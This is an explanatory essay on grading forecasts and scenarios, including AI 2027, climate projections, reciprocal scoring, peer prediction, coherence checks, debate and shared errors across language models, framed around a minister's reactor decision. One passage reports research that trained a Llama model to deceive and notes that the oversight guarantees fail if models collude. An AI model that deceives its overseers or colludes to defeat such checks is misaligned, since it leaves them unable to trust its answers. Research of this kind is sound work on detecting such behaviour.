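That would be a useful filter for a laboratory with more ideas than computing time. But all five models underestimated the size of large changes, and their accuracy depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on one task and 2% on a leaf-classification task. Bansal and colleagues could find these errors because each experiment produced a score to compare with the prediction.

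## Scenarios scored after the events

Bansal and colleagues could compare every prediction with a result because machine-learning experiments are quick. Scenarios about countries or whole industries can only be checked years later, and few people go back to do it. Nearly everyone who has done so graded human-written scenarios.

### The nearest thing to a graded AI scenario

Nobody seems to have published a study grading a long-range strategic scenario written by an AI, but researchers have graded shorter pieces. In *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked versions of ChatGPT whose training data stopped in September 2021 about events in 2022. Some prompts asked for a prediction, and others asked for a story set later in which characters look back on the events. Across 100 prompts, GPT-4 was significantly more accurate when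 asked for a story than when asked for a prediction.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) later found the opposite, with models doing better when asked directly than when asked for a narrative. With narratives, the Brier scores of twelve models ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4.1 to 0.30 for GPT-4o-mini, and two models did worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always answering 50%.

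In both studies the researchers chose the questions. *Time-R1* (2025) instead let a model invent news for the months from July 2024 onwards and measured how close in meaning its items were to real news from the same month. This measure mostly rewards getting the topic right. "Parliament approves six reactors" is close in meaning to "Parliament rejects six reactors", and a bland enough headline will resemble real news from any month.

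*Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) is closer to the minister's case. Its scenarios cover subjects such as European ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050, so none can be scored against events before 2030. Experts couldn't tell the AI-written scenarios from human ones. They rated GPT-3.5's scenarios the lowest of the three models', but those scenarios still seemed more human than the ones people wrote.

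Some AI-written scenes are set on dates that have now passed. *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* had models write scenes set in January 2026, in which a Federal Reserve economist reviews the figures for 2025. It ran 500 trials for each model and measure, with prompts that varied who had won the 2024 election. Every model predicted a better economy under Kamala Harris. Researchers could now check the scenes in which Donald Trump won against the actual figures, but they can't check the Harris scenes because she lost.

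### Turning a story into a speed

The most thoroughly graded scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues. *AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates first its programming and then its research, and has AI far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. Unlike most scenario planners, the authors said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and they included many dates and figures. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

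*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by two of the scenario's authors, grades the part of AI 2027 that covers 2025. It estimates a "pace of progress" for each of 15 quantitative predictions, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, and the paper estimates the pace at 0.44.

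| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors grouped the 15 predictions into categories, averaged within each category and then combined the categories. This gave a pace of 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average, which they summarised as about 65%. Without the grouping, the average would have been 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less informative than what AI could do.

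That is a sensible reason, but the choice changes the conclusion. The scenario's leap from automated programming to superhuman AI starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, 21 months becomes 32, which puts the start in December 2027. At 84%, it becomes 25 months and the start is in May. (The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their own adjusted date to mid-2028.)

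One of the measures came from the research group METR, which tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in the model behind the original scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the authors' published graph, because they had drawn the graph incorrectly.

The most disputed figure was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. A post on the blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and that it had progressed at only 17% of the predicted pace. Two of the forecasters replied that the figure was so low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose they believed in April 2025 that AI made research 30% faster, and expected 50% by the end of the year. If they now think it was really 10% in April and 30% in December, uplift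 rose by the 20 points they predicted. Measured from their old starting point, it didn't rise at all, so its pace was zero. Both calculations are reasonable, but the first measures how much uplift grew, while the second measures whether it reached the forecast level.

### Grading the sentences

The authors graded the rest of the 2025 story in prose, passage by passage, and concluded that most of it was on pace. They gave verdicts such as "fairly accurate" without using a scale. They marked as correct the prediction that AI assistants would order takeaways and fill in spreadsheets but struggle to attract users. Another prediction was that programmers would give coding agents instructions through workplace chat apps such as Slack. This was uncommon, but agents were working more independently, so the authors judged the prediction correct in spirit.

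They marked themselves down for describing the race between companies as much less close than it was, and gave themselves little credit for a passage about training methods that was already true when they wrote it. It was harder to score their claim that AI models in normal use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They called this a potential counterexample, but pointed to a footnote that excluded incidents users had provoked, and left the matter open.

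A different grader could have reached different verdicts on the same evidence. The scenario said companies would update their models "frequently", and the authors counted more frequent releases as confirmation. One reader had taken "frequently" to mean retraining every day or week, and would have given the claim a B or B minus.

Other forecasters have also had trouble deciding whether a prediction came true. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Amid news of dozens of AI proofs, the author first decided that the prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous, since an AI can prove a theorem worthy of such a journal long before the journal accepts a paper. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* gives an A+ to a prediction of AI-generated novels, based on a novella whose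 text came almost entirely from ChatGPT. A reader thought the grade too generous because a human author had guided the work throughout.

Errors can arise even in listing a scenario's claims. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* grades a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, using a language model to extract the predictions. The model sometimes merged several predictions into one, so a single wrong detail could cause three correct predictions to be scored as a miss. The human evaluator also made an error, overlooking a prediction even though its sentence contained the word "predict".

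In 2026, an independent tracker that divides AI 2027 into 53 predictions rated 27 of them (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, and the other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. Predictions about security and government were doing better than those about AI's abilities. The tracker's 51% is a share of predictions, so it can't be compared directly with the authors' 65%, which measures speed.

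### A far-fetched scenario that partly happened

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had studied the authors' models before publication and made its own forecasts with them. It expected "superhuman coders", AI that outperforms a top company's best engineers, in 2032. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), FutureSearch wrote that the scenario "felt farfetched to us at the time". A year later, its forecasters found many of the details alarmingly close to events.

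In the scenario, training an AI to write code also makes it good at hacking, and in January 2027 the company keeps such a model to itself. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, a skill that had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic limited access to about 40 organisations.

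These forecasters knew the subject and had spent far more time on it than a minister's officials would spend on a draft. If they had rejected whatever seemed far-fetched, they would have rejected things that happened within a year. NASA's managers made this mistake about commercial spaceflight. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives another example. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon solve major open problems in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". The median AI researcher in a 2024 survey expected such solutions in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

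Still, some of FutureSearch's parallels are loose. In the scenario, the government and the leading company purge "AI safety sympathizers" from the project in 2027. FutureSearch matched this with the Pentagon labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused some of its demands. In both cases officials treated concern about safety as disloyalty, but a government falling out with an AI company is nearly the reverse of the close partnership in the scenario. Someone who looks for parallels after the events has a year of news to choose from. FutureSearch acknowledged that it couldn't measure how many details were right or how close they were, and it moved its forecast only from 2032 to 2031.

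These cases also can't show how often far-fetched scenarios come true, because people remember the ones that did and rarely go back to the rest. To find out, researchers would have to collect plausibility ratings for many scenarios in advance and then score every one against what happened.

### Marked again in August

AI progress sped up in 2026, and the scenario's score rose. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace of progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace in August. At 75%, the leading company would be able to replace its human programmers with AI by mid-2027.

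Some of the rise may have come from a change in what the authors graded, not from faster progress. They dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss, and those about computing power in late 2025. They described the changes as minor, and it makes sense to stop grading predictions whose deadlines have passed. But comparing 65% with 70% to 90% would be fairer if they had also published the August score for the original 15 predictions.

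Their biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown in the survey they had chosen to measure it. AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. In the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader replied that the survey deserved more trust than the authors' impressions, because they mostly hear from people interested in AI. One author suggested that they could have left the category out, since public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is a fair point about timelines, but removing a measure after it has failed always improves the score.

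The authors called the scenario's section on mid-2026, in which China merges its AI projects into a national effort, "more of a miss". The pace method can't express this well because it assumes that the scenario's events will happen eventually, so it can't distinguish an event that will never happen from one that is late. The authors also graded a claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind. They put the actual gap at about four months in one version of their post and about seven in another, and called the prediction basically right in both.

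Outsiders have judged AI 2027 favourably. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts of the period, based partly on its authors' own figure of 70% to 90%. His independent evidence is about revenue. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Which claims to count

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In March 2026, *How did Leopold do?* called revenue his clearest miss, because he had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best available figure was $60 billion. Readers objected that the prediction was off by less than a factor of two and still had months to go, and the evaluator softened the wording. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic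 together had revenue of $100 billion a year, so the prediction came true on time if the companies' revenues can be added together.

A reader of that evaluation then built a scorecard covering the essay's first two years and rated three predictions as on track: AI's growing abilities, the pace of scaling and the rise in investment. The reader left two others open, including human-level AI by 2027, and rated one as wrong. The essay had predicted that openly available models would fade, but Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leaders. This miss may matter more than any of the successes, because the essay's case for a national race depended heavily on American companies keeping their secrets.

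The State of AI Report (2026) has a much longer record. Each year it publishes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and later grades them publicly, with a reason for each verdict. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions.

The partial verdicts have become more important. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were hits, five were partial and three were misses, so the success rate is 20% if only hits count and 70% if partial verdicts count too. One of the five was a prediction that a backlash against data centres would affect the 2026 elections. The State of AI Report explains that opposition to data centres did become a campaign issue, but the prediction had also called for an effect on the results.

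Without stated probabilities, nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is good. If each prediction claimed certainty and only full hits count, the Brier score is 0.52, about twice as bad as answering 50% every time. But the predictions are deliberately about events that don't usually happen in a given year, and being right about half of those could be impressive. Many of the misses also came true later. A 2018 prediction that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war was a miss in 2019 but obviously true by 2022.

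Among the predictions made from 2018 to 2024, those about industry scored 75% and those about geopolitics and investment scored 38%. The low scores are discouraging for the minister's scenario, which depends on a neighbour's politics and on investment in reactors, but each of the weak categories had only four predictions.

The choice of claims can even reverse the verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI, and only one of the five it had settled came true. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd looked mainly at numerical forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public, and found that nearly all expected too little progress. Both findings can be right, because bold claims by famous people tend to overestimate progress, while median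 survey answers tend to underestimate it.

### Climate and The Limits to Growth

Older scenarios can be checked against more years of data. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, without saying which were more likely. Michael Raupach and colleagues checked them in 2007 and found that carbon dioxide emissions had grown by more than 3% a year from 2000 to 2004, compared with 1.1% a year in the 1990s. This was faster than in even the most fossil-fuel-intensive scenarios. In 2021, Matthew Burgess and colleagues compared a later set, the baseline scenarios from the IPCC's fifth assessment, with data for 2005 to 2017 and found that emissions had grown more slowly than projected.

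The two studies graded different scenarios, so they don't contradict each other, but either could have misled someone who read only that one. A few years of history are only one sample of how events could have gone, and China's industrial boom made the early 2000s unusual. A scenario that looked too cautious in 2007 might have looked about right ten years later.

Burgess and colleagues also worked out where the error came from, by splitting emissions into four factors:

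emissions = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (emissions / energy)

Most of the gap came from GDP per person, which had grown more slowly than the scenarios assumed. Such a breakdown can also expose a scenario whose total is right only because its errors cancel out. If GDP per person turned out 10% lower than projected and emissions per unit of energy 11% higher, total emissions would match the projection almost exactly (0.90 × 1.11 ≈ 1.00), and grading only the total would miss both errors.

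A projection can also fail even though the model behind it is sound. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, and found that 10 were consistent with what happened. Some of the others failed because they used wrong estimates of emissions and other influences on the climate. When the researchers corrected for this, 14 of the 17 were consistent. The physics was better than the first score suggested, but a government that relied on one of the failed projections would still have planned for the wrong temperature.

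*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model of population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources to produce a set of scenarios running to 2100. In 2008 Graham Turner compared them with data for 1970 to 2000. The data fitted the "standard run" much better than the scenarios with better technology or stabilising policies. In the standard run, the world carries on as before and collapses in the middle of the 21st century. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data, ten variables and four scenarios. This time, two scenarios other than the standard run fitted best. Growth stops within a decade or so in both, but only one ends in collapse.

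Herrington noted that the scenarios often differed only slightly up to 2020 and diverge much more afterwards. A close match up to 2020 therefore supports growth until then, which most people expected anyway, but hardly supports collapse afterwards.

AI 2027 may have the same weakness. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts complained that it is two stories, one of fairly steady progress until early 2027 and one of an enormous leap after that, and that getting the first right doesn't establish the second. The blog post had argued that people who expect such a leap and people who don't will predict much the same things until AI is very advanced. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, disagreed. He expects evidence that separates the two views before then, though he thinks it will need careful interpretation. If he is right, the grades for 2026 and 2027 should be more informative than the one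 for 2025.

The minister's two branches will also look much alike at first, because the main difference between ordering the reactors and waiting is the money spent until they are due to supply power. Demand, gas prices and the neighbour's politics could follow the scenario closely until 2033, and the minister could still be unsure whether a shortage is coming, unless someone has identified in advance which events would show whether it is.

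## Scoring advice without waiting for outcomes

The minister has until the end of the month to sign, so anything that happens in 2033 will come too late to help. Some methods can grade advice within days by comparing it with other advisers' views or checking it for contradictions. These methods rely on an assumption instead of the outcome, usually that different advisers make different mistakes.

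### Forecasting the forecasters

Reciprocal scoring pays skilled forecasters to predict what other skilled forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide people with good forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone forecasts the same thing, such as the chance of a national power shortage by 2041, and earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. The organisers can work out the payments as soon as the forecasts are in.

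Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other may not reward honest work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same answer. Suppose the estimated chance of a shortage is 50% from a lazy guess, 10% after a quick search, and 30% after a week spent modelling the grid. If all three give the same one of these answers, they all win and none of them can gain by switching, so the prize alone gives them no reason to do the modelling. But if Anna always does the modelling, and the others know that at least one person will, Bob and Charlie can win only by saying 30%. They then have a reason to do the modelling too, as long as the prize is worth the effort.

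This argument assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, but the answer doesn't have to be right. If all three models of the grid assume that a reactor takes five years to build, the forecasters could agree on 30% when 60% would be nearer the mark, and still collect the prize. A simple formula shows why:

forecast = truth + shared error + personal error

Subtracting one person's forecast from another's cancels the truth and the error they share, leaving the difference between their personal errors. Reciprocal scoring therefore gives people a reason to reduce their personal errors but can't detect an error they all make.

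Reciprocal scoring can discourage someone from correcting a shared error. An engineer who knows about long construction delays would lose money by using that knowledge if the other team didn't have it. Karger and colleagues reply that a large team will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But fifty copies of one language model are far from independent, and the chance that they all miss it could be close to 90%.

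### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people, recruited online, to forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of the month. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to come closest to the actual outcomes. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win the same prizes only by lottery.

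The median standardised error score (lower is better) was −0.53 for people rewarded for matching events, −0.52 for people rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, people rewarded for matching events did slightly better, at −0.61 compared with −0.51.

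Predicting the experts' forecasts reduced accuracy only slightly. But the panel seems to have consisted of 17 superforecasters competing to match the actual outcomes, so its members still had an incentive to be accurate. That incentive is missing when two teams forecast 2041 and each is rewarded only for matching the other.

The second study was closer to the minister's problem. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of Covid with no change in policy and under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies, such as a national mask mandate. Nobody can observe the deaths under a policy the government didn't adopt. The teams worked separately for two weeks and ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020.

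The forecasts that assumed no change in policy were easier to check, and they were too low. The two teams' combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were nearly 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in just the first nine months of 2021. The 2020 figure was within the range the forecasters had considered reasonable, but the 2021 figure was almost three times their estimate. The close agreement between the teams did not reveal these errors.

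The ranking may still have been good, because a forecaster can underestimate total deaths and be right about which policy would prevent the most. Later research supported the teams' judgment that banning large gatherings would do little. It found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy, but the order they considered was stricter than most real ones. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that what they reported had sometimes differed from what they believed, typically by a small amount.

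In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose extending the method to long-range scenarios, explanations, policies and the choice of questions. One team would predict how plausible the other found a scenario, or how insightful it found an explanation, and get feedback within days. They call this a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it reduced noise or bias or helped to predict measurable events. That caution is especially important for AI-written scenarios. If both teams found the same story about cold winters compelling, they could predict each other's ratings perfectly without learning whether the story was true.

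### Rewarding answers that others don't expect

Reciprocal scoring penalises the engineer for knowing more than everyone else. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, can reward such a person. Each participant answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

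score for an answer = log(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose 100 energy specialists say whether the minister's first reactor will be running by 2041. Thirty say no, although the group's typical prediction was that only 15 would. "No" then scores log(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69, and "yes" scores log(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. (The full method also rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.)

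People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, and the scoring relies on this. Someone who honestly expects a delay will expect the rest of the group to underestimate how many people share that view, and so will expect "no" to score well. In theory, honesty is the best strategy if the group is large, the others are honest and everyone started from the same beliefs. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. An honest answer can still be wrong, and a newly fashionable mistake would also score well because it would be more common than the group predicted.

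Bayesian truth serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts another of these methods to language models. A small model estimates the probability of model B's answer to a question, then estimates it again after seeing model A's answer to the same question. Model A's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. If A's answer raises the probability of B's answer from 20% to 60%, A scores log 3, or about 1.1. The idea is that an informative answer, unlike a made-up one, helps predict what others will say.

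Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions, hiding the known answers from the scoring method. They trained a Llama model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the model that calculated the scores was about sixty times smaller. In other tests, model judges that simply rated the answers did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

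This is encouraging for a department that has to check a model more capable than any it trusts. However, the mathematical guarantees don't cover models that collude, and Qiu and colleagues leave that problem to further research. The method also protects mainly against lying. If a model sincerely expects a reactor to take five years and the other models expect the same, its answer won't count against it. A model that correctly said seventeen years could get a negative score, because its answer might make the others' answers harder to predict.

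### Contradictions that cost money

A department can also test an adviser without consulting anyone else, by asking for the probabilities of linked events and checking whether they are coherent, meaning consistent under the rules of probability. Suppose an AI says there is a 20% chance that the country's first power shortage will come between 2027 and 2034, and a 20% chance that it will come between 2035 and 2041. In a separate conversation, it gives a 60% chance of a shortage at some point from 2027 to 2041, although the first two probabilities add up to 40%.

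If the minister treated these probabilities as fair prices, a gambler could exploit them. The minister would sell the gambler a £20 ticket on each of the two shorter periods and buy a £60 ticket on the whole period. Each ticket pays £100 if its event happens.

| What happens | Minister's net payment at the start | Minister receives | Minister pays out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shortage in 2027–2034 | £20 | £100 | £100 | £20 loss |
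| First shortage in 2035–2041 | £20 | £100 | £100 | £20 loss |
| No shortage | £20 | nothing | nothing | £20 loss |

A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used his theorem to test 15 models. They asked each model, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 linked events about a share's next-day return, and calculated the largest profit a gambler could guarantee for each pound staked. In the minister's case, this profit is £20 on stakes of £300, or about £0.07 per pound.

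The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Their accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Adding a news headline about the company made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase its incoherence tenfold. AI-written scenarios are detailed, so officials might get more coherent probabilities by asking for them in a new conversation that leaves the scenario out.

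Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

### Do coherent forecasters make better forecasts?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to forecasters built on models that are now old, including GPT-4o and o1-mini. Less consistent forecasters generally had worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. The most informative check tested whether the probability of one event, multiplied by the probability of another given the first, matched the probability of both. Inconsistency on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on one set of questions. The simplest check, whether the probabilities that something will and won't happen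 add up to 100%, had a correlation of 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another.

Officials can use the best of these checks on a scenario. For example, if an AI gives each of the ten steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, then the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. The AI contradicts itself if it separately gives the sequence 40%.

The correlations may exist partly because better models tend to do better on most tests. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything, much as an ignorant adviser can pass many of the tests in the formal theory.

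In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared ways of repairing the forecasts of a GPT-5.1 system that could search the news. A language model without special training removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. They also trained a model to make the repairs using the reasoning behind each related forecast. It reduced contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% without the reasoning. But its training included questions with known outcomes, so its success depended partly on feedback that the minister can't get for 2041.

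The link between coherence and accuracy is also uncertain in people. Mellers, Baker and colleagues note in *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017) that most earlier studies had found only a weak connection. In their own surveys, superforecasters did at least as well as other forecasters and students on tests of coherence.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that correcting people's contradictory probabilities can be worthwhile. They gave 50 British intelligence analysts an invented case in which a detained man belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe and which of those traits the man had. They estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. By Bayes' rule, and assuming the traits were independent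 within each tribe, the right answers were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

Half the analysts had just been trained in a standard intelligence technique, analysis of competing hypotheses, and used it for the task. They listed the hypotheses and the evidence in a grid, rated how well each piece of evidence fitted each hypothesis, and favoured the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Their estimates were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for analysts who used any approach they liked. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the technique helped. Analysts who used it were much better at judging which traits were informative, but their probabilities were no more accurate.

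The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% with the technique and 154% without it. The researchers replaced each analyst's answers with the closest set of numbers that added up to 100%. If an analyst said 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for example, they took five points off each. The correction cut the average error across all the analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts brought the error down to 9 points, 61% below the original 23.

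Much of that improvement required no knowledge of the case. Giving each tribe 25% would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, 41% less than the analysts' original error. Mandel and colleagues found that correcting and averaging random numbers brought a comparable gain. Still, the analysts' pooled answer was more accurate than an even split. Pooling also improved the ranking of the tribes, which it could not do for random numbers, so the analysts had some knowledge to combine.

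The correction worked for the tribes because the man had to belong to one of them and most of the analysts' estimates were too high. If the minister's officials corrected their probabilities for a set of scenarios in the same way, they would divide all the probability among the futures someone had thought to write about.

### An opponent or a critic

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The researchers hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one.

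The best-known test comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story picked one. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

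The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine, but there is no text from 2041 to quote. In a debate about the delayed cable, one model could cite the neighbour's past delays and the other could cite projects the neighbour finished on time, and all of these facts could be true. The judge would have to decide how relevant each fact is to the 2030s, and a skilled debater may sway that decision using only true statements.

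A critic has the narrower job of finding the assumption on which the advice rests. A good critic would notice that the minister's scenario allows about fourteen years from ordering the reactors to steady power. If the first reactor took seventeen years to build, as Flamanville 3 did, it would not supply power until the end of 2043, even if construction started on the day the minister signed. Both branches of the scenario would then need emergency gas in 2041, which would remove the main argument for signing this month.

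Criticism like this is useful because it replaces a question about 2041 with one that an engineer can answer today. A model asked for objections will nearly always produce some, so the officials shouldn't be impressed by a long list. For each objection, they should ask whether it would change the advice if it were right, and whether anyone can check it outside the conversation. A critic can also miss the construction schedule, especially if it learned about reactors from the same texts as the model that wrote the scenario.

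### When the models share a mistake

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be less useful for catching one another's mistakes, even though they make fewer.

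A large panel doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts k votes with an average correlation of r into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

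This number can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6, however many models join the panel. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of independent judges with the same individual records would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people. People disagreed a lot on some of the questions, so the panel might do better on questions with clearer answers.

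Voting did even worse in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 test of 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a different answer.

Coherence checks can expose some errors that models share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models about opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and a reader can tell this without knowing the right answer. If both accept only the false claim, their answers are coherent and agree, so the check misses the error. In the models' written answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes, contradictions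 revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. Training a model to be consistent can make the check less effective, because it removes contradictions but may leave the false beliefs in place.

Using models from different companies helped less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues also estimated what the models took to be true from their internal activity. By one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly. The chance that two models are both wrong depends on how often each is wrong as well as on the correlation:

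chance both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 5.5%. A second model from another company is a poor choice if its errors are less correlated with the first model's but much more frequent.

Disagreement between models is often more useful to a minister than agreement. If fourteen models give an estimate of five years to build a reactor and one gives seventeen, a majority vote would settle on five, but an official who looked into the different estimate could check how long recent reactors have taken.

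## Scoring a scenario by near-term events

Nobody can score the minister's whole scenario before 2041, but if electricity demand is going to double and the neighbouring country is going to delay its cable, there should be signs by 2028. Officials can name those signs now and check whether they appear. Each sign is an indicator, a dated, observable event that is more likely under one scenario than under another.

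### From a story to dated questions

The officials first identify the claims the scenario depends on. The shortage happens only if data centres push up peak demand, the cable is late and the country keeps relying on gas. They then match each claim with an event that an outsider could check on a stated date.

Next, they estimate how likely each event is under each scenario. Suppose scenario A is the shortage and scenario B is the cheap-power corner of the planners' scenario grid, where demand stays flat and imports flow freely.

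| Claim | Indicator | Chance under A | Chance under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres push up demand | Peak demand in winter 2027–28 is at least 6% higher than in winter 2025–26 | 70% | 30% |
| The cable is late | The neighbour has signed no construction contract by 30 June 2028 | 70% | 30% |
| The country relies on gas | Gas supplies a larger share of electricity in 2028 than in 2026 | 70% | 30% |

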